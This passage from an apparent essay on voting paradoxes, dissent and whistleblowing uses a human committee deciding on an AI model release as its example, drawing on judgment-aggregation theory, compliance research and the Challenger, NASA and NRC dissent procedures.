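Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the release that follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox. They discovered it in courts, where a majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract and a majority that the defendant broke it, while a different majority finds that he isn't liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. The company releases the model if the three members vote on the conditions and accept what follows, but not if they vote on the release directly.

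The gap can be much wider. In a committee of seven, each condition could pass by 4 to 3 with only one member accepting both, so the company would release a model that six of the seven wanted to hold back. If the company added a third condition, all three could pass even if no member thought the model was ready.

List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, describes the underlying conflict as a trilemma. For all but the simplest problems, a group's procedure can have at most two of three desirable properties: it works for any consistent set of opinions, it never accepts what a majority rejects, and it always gives consistent and complete answers. Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, lets groups leave questions open, which he thinks more natural than making them answer everything. Even then, if the group must accept whatever follows from its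 judgments, and some further conditions hold, including one like Arrow's about third options, some fixed set of members gets its way whenever they all agree. If the procedure treats everyone equally, that set must be the whole group. As a group, Dana, Eli and Fay would then accept neither condition, and the company would have no basis for a release.

### Reasons or results?

Pettit thinks groups should vote on the reasons for a decision. As Kornhauser and Sager explain his view, a group may impose a decision on an objecting member only if the group has committed itself to propositions that support the decision and the member has had a chance to contest them. If the company voted this way, Eli could learn why it was releasing the model and which vote he had lost.

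Kornhauser and Sager object that this gives too little weight to what people conclude overall. They imagine a panel of three deciding whether to cut car emissions drastically, which makes sense only if serious warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. A panellist may think each condition more likely than not and still doubt that both hold. Similarly, if Dana is 65% confident of each condition in her own case, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only about 42% confident that both hold. She would then vote yes on each condition but no on the release. All three members would oppose the release, but a vote on the reasons would still approve it.

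Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Kornhauser and Sager report a result by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that voting on the conclusion is at least as good at avoiding false positives, and voting on the reasons at avoiding false negatives. Suppose each of three members has an independent 70% chance of being right about each condition, and votes for release only if she thinks both hold. The chances that the committee approves the release are:

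| | Vote on the conditions | Vote on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 17% | 11% |
| Neither holds | 5% | 2% |

When a release must meet two conditions, a company that fears a dangerous release more than an unnecessary delay should have its members vote on the release itself rather than on each condition separately.

The advice changes if either condition alone would justify release. Of the four who outvoted the committee member, two might think the model too weak to do serious harm and two might think it dangerous but well guarded. If the three dissenters accept neither claim, each claim loses by 5 to 2, although the release passes by 4 to 3. Kornhauser and Sager discuss a similar split over abortion law, in which a third of the voters want to ease restrictions for the sake of equality and another third for the sake of autonomy. They think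 the shared judgment that the existing law is unjust is reason enough to change it, because people may be surer of that judgment than of any principle behind it. Their argument is less convincing for a safety decision, because whoever monitors the model after release needs to know whether the company is relying on the model's weakness or on its safeguards, and a majority of the committee has rejected each of those claims.

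Voting on reasons also commits a group to consistency over time, as Kornhauser and Sager point out. If the committee releases one model because it finds a filter adequate, and later delays another because it finds the same filter inadequate, it needs new evidence about the filter to justify both decisions to a dissenter. She may reasonably hold her colleagues to their earlier finding or ask what has changed.

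What she owes them after such a split depends largely on who chose the order of the questions, and when. If the committee settled on a method before anyone knew how people would vote, she has the usual reasons to accept the result, since the method could just as easily have favoured her. If the chair listened to the discussion and then called a vote on the conditions because a direct vote would have failed, the chair did more than the committee to determine the result. She would then have good grounds to ask for another vote, and it would be unfair to tell her that the majority wanted the release.

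Kornhauser and Sager recommend that a court's judges vote on which method to use. This works less well once everyone knows the likely result, because Eli and Fay would choose the method that blocks the release. A company would do better to choose the method in advance. It could require a majority for the release itself and, where any one of several grounds would justify releasing a model, a majority for at least one of those grounds.

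## When may a member refuse, resign or report outside the organisation?

A member can support the way her committee makes decisions and still be free not to carry out one of them. Some faults cancel the duty to comply, so that the vote gives her no reason to cooperate. Others only outweigh the duty, in which case she still owes her colleagues something when she refuses.

### When the duty weakens or lapses

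A vote on something outside the committee's remit creates no duty, even if the committee has authority over most releases. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues similarly in *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians) that even if a government has authority in general, one of its offices, practices, laws or actions may have none. If a lawfully elected president demands sex from an intern, she has no duty to comply.

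Basic rights limit what any collective decision can require. Brennan imagines an officer arresting someone who has escaped from slavery, as the Fugitive Slave Act required. He thinks a theory of authority is wrong if it implies that bystanders had to let the officer do this. Suppose the committee voted to release a model that reveals patients' medical records to anyone who asks. The patients' right to privacy would give a member a reason to refuse even if the release did more good than harm, because the majority has no power to waive that right.

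Withheld information also undermines a vote, but the committee can often correct the problem. González-Ricoy compares overruling misinformed voters to soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice that someone made in ignorance or not quite freely. John Stuart Mill's classic example is seizing a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Once he knows, he may still want to cross. Likewise, the majority may still want to release the model after seeing a test result that someone kept from them. The member should therefore show them the result and ask for another vote. If they vote the same way, she needs another ground for refusing.

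Grave harm can outweigh the duty to comply, and González-Ricoy accepts that his reasons for complying may not be decisive when the majority is grossly mistaken. Irreversible harm gives the member a further reason not to comply. Rosebury (2021), in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority*, argues that a majority's view has some moral weight but not necessarily enough to settle what is right. He adds that voters must be able to change their minds, partly because the electorate itself changes. By his rough count, deaths and eighteenth birthdays alter the electorate of England and Wales by about five million people every four years. Someone who loses a vote can usually hope to win a later one. But if the company publishes the model's weights, no later vote can recall them, so the member gives up more by complying than she would with a launch that the company could reverse.

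The last condition is that the costs fall on people who had no say. González-Ricoy restricts his defence of majority rule to decisions that affect only the group's own members, and even there he makes an exception for people without a vote, such as children. Derek Parfit imagined an electorate that favours an energy policy benefiting its own members but greatly damaging future generations. He thought that whether such a policy is democratically legitimate is a separate question from whether it is right. Rosebury agrees, and allows that the vote may count for less because the people it harms most are not yet born. He contrasts this with a village vote on where to put a flower garden, in which the majority's preference clearly counts for something.

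People a model might injure are more like Parfit's future generations than like the villagers. The committee's vote still has some weight. González-Ricoy notes that a duty to obey may have other sources when his own reasons fail, and the member may have promised to cooperate. But the members' agreement among themselves can justify less as outsiders bear more of the risk.

### From recorded objection to obstruction

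What the member may do also depends on how far it interferes with the decision. A recorded objection hardly interferes at all. She writes down how she voted, what evidence she relied on and what she expects to happen, and the launch goes ahead. This places almost no burden on her colleagues, so it needs little justification. The record can be very important later. ASME's *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action* reports that the engineers who had warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986, were vindicated when they produced full records and notes made at the time. A record also protects the majority if a dissenter later exaggerates her warnings.

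Going to the board reopens the decision and may delay the launch while her colleagues defend what they thought they had settled. She should therefore have a reason beyond having lost, such as a new test result, a doubt about the committee's remit, or a danger serious enough for the board to consider. But a body the company recognises still makes the decision, and she does not impose her view on anyone if the board disagrees.

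Refusing to take part goes further, because the member withholds work that others are counting on, without permission from anyone who could excuse her. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, Allan McDonald, a manager at the company that made its booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A more senior manager signed instead, and the launch killed all seven people on board.

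Resigning withdraws all of the member's work, not just one signature. Her contract probably lets her leave, so in that respect the company has less to complain about than if she stayed and refused to sign. She needs a stronger reason to resign than to refuse mainly because of what other people lose. If she leaves after a 4 to 3 vote, four members who favoured release and two who opposed it will vote on the next model, unless her successor is as cautious as she was. Resigning may also achieve too little, since strangers are no safer if nobody learns why she left.

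External whistleblowing involves people whom the company did not choose to consult. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organisation, to the proper supervisory authorities, and to the public through the media, and says that the last raise the most ethical questions. A regulator can check a claim in confidence before acting, whereas a published story cannot be taken back and, if mistaken or careless, may damage innocent colleagues or tell people how to misuse the model. A member who goes to the media should therefore have a reason for bypassing the regulator, such as that no regulator has the power to act.

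Obstruction, such as deleting the release files, needs the most justification because it takes the decision away from other people, whereas whistleblowing gives them information and lets them decide what to do. The philosophers Gerhard Øverland and Christian Barry, whom González-Ricoy discusses, deny that a majority has any right to do wrong, but they accept that there are fewer permissible ways to stop a majority that votes from sincere conviction than one that votes from self-interest. So a member who thinks her colleagues are honestly mistaken has a weaker case for obstruction than one who knows they hid a test to protect their bonuses.

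She doesn't always have to try these responses in order. If the launch is an hour away and the board cannot meet until Thursday, she may have to go straight from objecting to refusing.

### Complicity, and why refusing is not stopping

Someone who refuses to sign applies her judgment only to her own conduct, while someone who disables the launch also decides for everyone else. If the refusal is a mistake, a colleague can sign instead and the company loses little. If disabling the launch is a mistake, the company may lose a useful product and nobody gets a chance to correct the error. When several people can each stop a launch, the most pessimistic of them decides for all (the unilateralist's curse), but any number can decline to help without deciding for the rest. The difference between refusing and disabling shrinks when the launch requires one particular person's signature.

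Refusing may matter even if a colleague will sign anyway. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it, so his refusal may even speed up the research. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be doing the work, and he thought a theory based only on results could not explain why.

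Complicity is one explanation. A person is complicit in a wrong when she knowingly contributes to it, even if someone else is the main wrongdoer. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), hold that the seriousness of her complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how much her contribution matters to it, how responsible she is for what she did, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An engineer who deploys the model without having seen the test results is less complicit than a committee member who approves it knowing that it failed a crucial test. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) similarly argues that people in a hierarchy who have much less power than others to counteract an unjust practice should bear less of the responsibility for it.

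But complicity requires a moral wrong, and a mistaken decision is not always one. If the majority took a defensible view of a tolerable risk, a member who signs is not complicit, even if she dislikes the decision. If the decision is wrong, she can avoid complicity by withdrawing, so the wish to avoid it does not justify stopping anyone else. To go further than withdrawing, she needs a reason that concerns the people the model might injure.

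### Disobeying openly or in secret

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. He thought that people in a nearly just society should normally tolerate some unjust laws, as long as the burden is spread fairly evenly over time and is not too heavy for anyone. He considered civil disobedience a reasonable response to clear and substantial injustice, above all to violations of equal basic liberties, after ordinary good-faith appeals have failed. Rawls also required minorities with equally good grounds to coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could undermine respect for law.

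Rawls treated conscientious refusal separately from civil disobedience. A pacifist who won't serve in the army is disobeying a direct order and need not be trying to persuade anyone. A committee member who declines to sign is like the pacifist. If she publishes the test results under her own name, she is closer to civil disobedience. Leaking them anonymously does not meet Rawls's definition of it.

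Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as "political vigilantism", because it crosses the boundaries around those secrets to challenge the allocation or use of power. She thinks it may still be permissible if the whistleblower acts within suitable constraints and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that even covert disobedience can be right, and that people sometimes have a duty to disobey.

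An employee who discloses openly may lose her job and face a lawsuit, so Rawls's model is demanding for her. It is also narrower than Delmas's test. The public might need to know that three of seven members found the safety evidence inadequate even if nobody acted unjustly, and Rawls's conditions would not cover that disclosure. Delmas is writing about governments, however. A company's secrets mostly protect its owners, so disclosing them is easier to justify than disclosing secrets a state keeps for its citizens' safety, but the member has probably personally promised to keep them.

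In *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, Boot argues against defending leaks of classified information by appeal to an individual right, and proposes a justification defence instead. A right to speak would normally cover foolish disclosures as well as wise ones, whereas a justification defence requires showing that there was good enough reason for the particular disclosure.

### Preventing harm, avoiding complicity or doing one's job

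The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five usual elements of whistleblowing. An insider discloses non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, avoids the usual chain of command, and does so to solve the problem. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about how well its products worked. Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs special justification because employees owe their firms some loyalty. Others reply that employment is an exchange of money for labour and creates no such duty. Even if they are right, the committee member may owe something to the colleagues who voted with her.

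Richard De George's conditions are the best known. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns;
3. she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has an obligation to go public only if, in addition:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong;
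5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He held that engineers must report safety problems to management but need not insist that management accept their standards. His fifth condition is demanding, because nobody can know how a company or regulator will react. The version in TU Delft's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering* requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Disclosure can be expensive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Theranos's lawyers cost Shultz and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars.

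Michael Davis thinks this approach does not fit actual whistleblowing. Whistleblowers often suffer badly without preventing any harm, and some expose wrongs that cause no obvious physical harm. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his observation that they are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. He therefore bases the duty on complicity. On his account, an employee must speak out if she believes, correctly and with good grounds, that her organisation is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that only current insiders count as whistleblowers. That would exclude Edward Snowden, who disclosed mass surveillance by the United States government.

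Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish "Extrema Ratio" theories, which treat whistleblowing as an exceptional last resort, from "Deontic" theories, which treat it as an ordinary duty. They think the two work best together. On the Deontic view, whistleblowing is part of how members of an organisation answer to one another for their use of its powers, and it lets the organisation correct itself. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, therefore treat it as part of an ethics of office. A committee member who discovers that a colleague has misused his position should report it, just as an accountant should report a false entry, without first calculating how much harm the report will prevent.

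This is attractive because it does not require heroism, but it depends on the company having a safe channel for reports. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* objects that disclosure should remain a last resort and not become a common way of holding officeholders accountable. The objection is persuasive when the disclosure is to a newspaper, but much weaker when it is a confidential report to the audit committee, which does the company little harm even if the suspicion is false.

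### Officials and fallible judgement

Many people believe that others may not resist democratic officials acting in their official role, even when they could resist a private person doing the same thing. Brennan calls this the Special Immunity Thesis and rejects it on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog. He points out that permission to do something does not oblige other people to let it happen, just as a boxer may dodge a punch that his opponent is allowed to throw.

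Brennan applies this to Estlund's jailer, who knows that a properly run trial has convicted an innocent man. Estlund thinks that even an unjust order can bind if the procedure meets his usual conditions, acts of that type are sometimes justified, and those who gave the order acted in good faith. Brennan finds it obvious that the jailer may let the man escape. When Estlund asks what makes the jailer the boss, Brennan answers that nobody is. He argues that the jailer may act because his judgment is correct, not because it is his, and that he coerces no one by refusing to jail someone.

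Brennan stipulates that the jailer knows, so his argument, like Arneson's, gives little guidance to someone who may be mistaken. Suppose 100 employees over the years feel certain a release is wrong, and 80 of them are correct. If they all decline to sign and others can replace them, the 20 who are mistaken cause short delays. If they all destroy the release files, those 20 wreck good launches, and their colleagues cannot overrule them. Brennan's argument therefore supports refusing much more strongly than it supports stopping others.

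Brennan's argument does not support violence against people who work at AI companies. He extends the ordinary rules of self-defence to officials, and those rules allow force only against severe wrongs, and generally only when the harm is imminent and nothing milder would prevent it. A disputed release does not meet those conditions, and opponents can still go to the board, regulators, courts and the press.

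### Three versions of the release

In the first version, all seven members have seen the same tests and argued honestly. The majority puts the chance of serious misuse at 1% and the dissenter puts it at 5%. In the second, the head of the launch team hid a failed test, and the dissenter finds a copy after the vote. In the third, the company has published a rule that outside testers will examine every model before release, and the committee votes to skip them, although nobody has found anything dangerous. The table gives each theory's likely verdict on an outside report if the dissenter has already raised the matter with the board and it did nothing.

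| | Disputed estimate | Concealed test | Broken published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George | Permitted if serious harm will follow, but not required | Permitted if the harm is serious, and required if her proof is convincing and publicity would prevent it | His conditions give no permission without serious harm |
| Davis | Not required unless the release is a serious wrong | Required if her work contributes to a serious wrong | Required if misleading the public is a serious wrong and her work contributes |
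| Bocchiola and Ceva | No misuse of office to report | A duty of office | A duty of office, even without harm |
| Delmas | Perhaps permitted, if the public ought to know of the split | Permitted within constraints | Permitted within constraints |

The dissenting member has a weak case for reporting the disputed estimate outside the company. De George's first condition assumes that the product will do harm, which is what the committee disagreed about, and her colleagues have already weighed everything she could show a regulator. She should record her objection, and the gap between 1% and 5% may be wide enough to take to the board. She may also refuse to sign if someone else can, particularly if strangers would bear most of the risk. Telling the public about the split would be easier to defend if the company had claimed that its experts were unanimous.

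Because the test was concealed, the vote loses most of its claim on her, whether or not the model is dangerous. She should take the result to the other members first, since some of the four may never have seen it. The theories differ most if the company has already published the model's weights and the board suppresses the result. De George would not require her to speak, because publicity can no longer prevent the harm, or at least not all of it. Davis would still require her to speak if her continuing work helps the company conceal what it did. Davis seems right, since people who use the model are still relying on a false account of its safety.

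A broken rule is a different sort of fault, because the model may still be safe. De George gives conditions under which going public is permissible, but he doesn't say it is wrong in every other case, so his conditions leave the question open. Bocchiola and Ceva have a clearer answer, because a committee that ignores a limit on its powers is misusing them. The rule was also an assurance to outsiders, who may have relied on it and were not present to waive it. The member can refuse to certify that the company followed its rule, and she can ask the board to enforce it. If the board instead changes the rule before the launch and announces the change, she no longer has a breach to report, even if she thinks the new rule is worse.

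## How do people respond to decisions they think mistaken?

Outvoted people usually go along with the result, but Novak thinks researchers have barely studied why. One common explanation is that they hope to win next time. She points out that people also accept the results of votes they don't expect to be repeated, such as referendums on joining the European Union. They may comply because people always have, because they begin to doubt their own judgment, because they don't want to stand alone, or because they believe the majority has a right to decide.

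The outvoted committee member could sign for any of these reasons, and only the last has much to do with duty. Experiments and surveys can show whether people comply and what makes them more willing to, but not whether they ought to. Even if every dissenter felt obliged to sign, they could all be wrong. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics that help the police gain compliance still need moral and legal scrutiny, and the same is true of companies. Suppose a chief executive has already decided to release a model, but holds a long meeting where everyone may speak because she knows that people who feel heard make less trouble. The meeting might get her the signatures, but it would not give anyone a duty to sign.

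The evidence matters for some arguments about duty. Consequentialists need to know whether one refusal makes others likely, and Estlund's case for authority relies partly on the claim that people comply less when they think they have no duty to.

### When people choose the rule themselves

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people cooperate more under a rule they voted for than under the same rule imposed on them. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma for money. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, that player got 60 and the other got 10.

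After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. A computer then either counted the votes or ignored them and chose at random. The students learned whether their votes had counted, but not how many people had voted each way. They then played ten more rounds. Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people, so comparing them with other groups would be misleading. The random override let Dal Bó and colleagues instead compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their votes had counted. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

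| Student's own vote | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The vote made a large difference to people who had wanted the fine but, at first, none to people who had opposed it. The opponents resemble the committee member, but only 17 students who opposed the fine were under a chosen one and 31 under an imposed one, so the true difference for them could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

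Opponents of the fine did cooperate more in later rounds if their group had chosen it. Over all ten rounds, they cooperated 44% of the time under a chosen fine and 26% under an imposed one. Dal Bó and colleagues think this was partly because opponents kept meeting partners who had voted for the fine and were cooperating. If the same happens in a company, an outvoted member who helps with a launch is more likely to do so because she sees her colleagues helping than because of the vote itself.

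The experiment is an imperfect model of compliance because a student who defected wasn't disobeying anything, only risking a fine. Cooperation also depended heavily on trust, because even with the fine, it paid only if the other player was at least 94% likely to cooperate. A vote may have helped mainly by making people more confident in one another. A follow-up paper, *The Democracy Effect*, fits this explanation. It confirms the effect in the 2010 data but reports none in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

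### Losing matters more than how one lost

If people cared mostly about procedure, those who lost a fair vote would accept the result almost as readily as those who won. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested this in 27 experimental comparisons in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In some, people read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and learned who had made it and whether it had gone their way. In others, the researchers gave school classes about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class decided. Afterwards, everyone answered "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?"

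Getting the preferred outcome made people more willing in all 27 comparisons. The procedure made a statistically significant difference in seven.

Most of these participants were teenagers, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,001 Swedish adults and a current political dispute over whether towns should be able to ban begging. Respondents read that either a referendum or the local council had made the decision. Getting the outcome they wanted raised their acceptance of the decision by 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. Holding a referendum instead of a council vote raised it by 0.024, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

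The procedure had little effect on acceptance, even though people thought the referendum was fairer. The referendum raised their rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.123, and each full point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.467, so the resulting increase in acceptance was only about 0.057. A small effect in the other direction cancelled more than half of that. Winning raised perceived fairness by 0.258, twice as much as the referendum did. People who lose a vote therefore tend to think less of the procedure than the winners do, even when both are judging the same one.

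This is a reason for the committee member to be careful when she suspects the vote was improper. She could ask whether she would have objected to the same meeting if it had ended 4 to 3 for delay. Her four colleagues have the opposite bias, so their satisfaction with the procedure is equally poor evidence that it was fair.

People who resist a decision may have unselfish reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues count an outcome as favourable if the person wanted it, for whatever reason. Someone may oppose a ban on begging for the sake of the beggars, much as the committee member opposes the release for the sake of strangers. The researchers' experiments mostly compared one respectable procedure with another. When they treated classes plainly unfairly, by making them vote again because the first vote had gone the wrong way, acceptance fell by 0.135, about half the effect of losing. So a company may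 gain little acceptance by replacing one decent procedure with a slightly better one, but it could lose a good deal by rigging a vote and being found out.

Outcomes also mattered in several other experiments. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people found decisions much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted. Pfeuffer and her co-authors found the same among 929 people judging how AI systems had allocated resources. In a 2019 experiment with 2,146 people in Ireland, acceptance fell with each mock referendum that a participant lost. A safety specialist who has lost every vote for a year may be much less willing to go along with the next one, even if each vote was fair.

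Listening to those on the losing side may make them a little more willing to accept a decision. In further work on how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson found that people accepted a decision more readily if politicians had listened and explained themselves, and that this worked better than following majority opinion. But it worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, which those who had lost were reluctant to believe.

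Nearly all this research is about citizens. Remcho notes in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* that most work on whether losers accept results is about elections, and that much less is known about particular policies. An employee who has argued with six colleagues may react differently from someone reading about a town council's decision, because she knows more about the question and has to keep working with the colleagues who won.

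### Does fair treatment make people obey?

The American psychologist Tom Tyler has done more than anyone to popularise the view that procedure matters most. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts, their opinion of both, and how often they broke laws. According to Hamilton's summary in *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), Tyler argues that people obey the law mainly because they think they should, not because they fear punishment. They are more likely to think so if they regard the authorities as legitimate, which depends largely on whether the authorities follow fair procedures. People judge procedures fair if, among other things, they can put their side, whether or not they win.

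Hamilton was impressed, particularly because Tyler had followed the same people over time. But she warned that his statistical models were only one way of explaining the patterns in his data, and that the results from the second interviews most needed repeating. Only 291 people in the second round had had a significant encounter with the police or courts. She also doubted that fair procedures could make up for very bad outcomes, suggesting that people who are short of potatoes may not stay loyal for long just because they can speak freely about potatoes.

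Tyler has kept to his main claim. Tyler (2015) maintains that perceived legitimacy influences compliance as well as fear of punishment does, or better. Recent work gives less support to the idea that fair treatment produces it:

- Nivette and Vegt (2025), in *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, described a traffic stop to 2,003 American adults and varied how the officer behaved. Better treatment improved people's opinion of the police, but had no significant effect on whether they said they would comply.
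- *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) followed 617 people in Baltimore, mostly in areas with a lot of crime, through three surveys. Those who thought the police fair in one survey were not noticeably more likely to feel obliged to obey in the next. There was some sign of the reverse, that people who already felt obliged later judged the police to be fairer.
- In *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice* (2026), respondents explained that they would comply because of wider social norms, and not necessarily because of anything the officer did.

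The Baltimore result is important because most surveys question people only once. If those who feel obliged also think the police are fair, a single survey cannot show which belief came first. Similarly, if one survey at a company found that the staff who trusted its release process were also the most willing to carry out its decisions, they might trust the process because they were already inclined to go along.

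*Procedural justice and legal compliance*, a review of the research, argues that fair treatment is valuable in its own right but makes only modest predictions about its effect on compliance. The same conclusion seems right for companies, where the committee owes its members a fair hearing whether or not it makes them more likely to comply.

### How an objection failed: *Challenger*

A company needs to know whether dissenters comply, but also whether their objections reach anyone who can act on them. In the well-documented case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people heard an objection, discussed it for hours and went ahead with the launch in January 1986.

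The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a telephone conference with NASA. The next morning would be exceptionally cold. Rubber seals in the boosters, called O-rings, stiffened in the cold and might let hot gas escape. The engineers advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers strongly challenged this advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

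Thiokol's side then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without asking the engineers to vote, and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended a launch. Allan McDonald refused to sign that recommendation.

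Part of the trouble was that the engineers' evidence looked unclear. They pointed to damage on the coldest flight, but the seals had also been damaged on a much warmer one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, showed that the pattern was clearer when flights without damage were included. The seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. The engineers' objection was correct, but they could have presented it better.

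Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove that it was safe. A release committee would easily miss a change like this. If the company requires proof of safety, a dissenter who says "the tests don't show that the model is safe" has made a complete argument. Colleagues who answer "But you can't show that it's dangerous" are asking her to prove something the company's rule doesn't require.

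The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the common view that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals, analysed it, and each time concluded that the risk was acceptable, until damage no longer alarmed them. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, insisting on correct procedure would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

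### NASA's three choices

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after managers dismissed engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. The agency's rules for managing space-flight projects now include a procedure for formal dissent. Under the 2021 version, a team member assessing a decision can agree, disagree but be willing to support the decision fully, or disagree and raise a formal dissent.

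The second choice resembles "disagree and commit", but the third makes the rule very different by giving someone who has lost an argument a respectable alternative to committing. A member can file a formal dissent when she thinks a disagreement is important enough for higher management to review. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations in one document. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The manager's decision goes on the project's record. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, she can appeal, as far as the head of NASA.

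This would have prevented one of the failures before *Challenger*. If someone inside NASA had formally made the engineers' objection, it would have had to go beyond Thiokol's managers and their immediate contacts. The other failures might still have occurred, because a badly presented chart would be no clearer to senior managers, and they too can ask for proof of danger.

NASA's shuttle launch in July 2006 illustrates the second choice. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they thought the main danger was to the shuttle. If foam damaged it, the crew could wait on the space station for rescue. The flight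 went well, but that does not show that Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed.

Scolese and O'Connor disagreed with the decision, but not strongly enough to think it wrong to go along with it. They could make that judgment because they had a fairly clear idea of who would be hurt if they were right, which the committee member may not have. NASA also requires astronauts or their official representative to consent to risks to their safety, but no AI company could get such consent from everyone a model might injure.

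### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. Under one, which applies before a decision is final, an employee whose approval is needed for a document can decline to give it and explain why in writing. Her managers have to respond, and her objection becomes part of the record, but they can still issue the document. This is close to what the committee member needs, because she would not have to sign something she thinks is wrong and the company would not have given her a veto.

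The NRC's other procedure, the differing professional opinion, is for challenging an established position. The employee submits her opinion in writing, and a panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews it. She can suggest candidates for one seat on the panel. A senior manager then decides what to do. The employee can appeal, and she can also ask the NRC to publish the case.

In 2013, Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant did not meet the terms of its licence. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than the licence assumed. The panel disagreed, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout. Another NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, had raised concerns in 1991 about cracks in steam generator tubes. In 2001,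 the NRC's independent advisory committee agreed that some of his concerns deserved further work.

The panel may have been right about the plant, so Peck's defeat does not show that the procedure failed. A fair procedure will reject many objections, since many objections are mistaken. Hopenfeld's case is more worrying, because people remain exposed to the risk during a ten-year wait.

The NRC forbids retaliation against staff who use these procedures, but staff can still fear it. An internal study in 2018 reported that some employees believed they had suffered for raising concerns, and that others kept quiet because they expected the same. Retaliation can be hard to prove when it consists of a duller assignment or a slightly worse appraisal. Fear of retaliation also makes the number of dissents hard to interpret, because a year without any could mean that staff were content or that they were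 afraid.

### How similar are AI companies?

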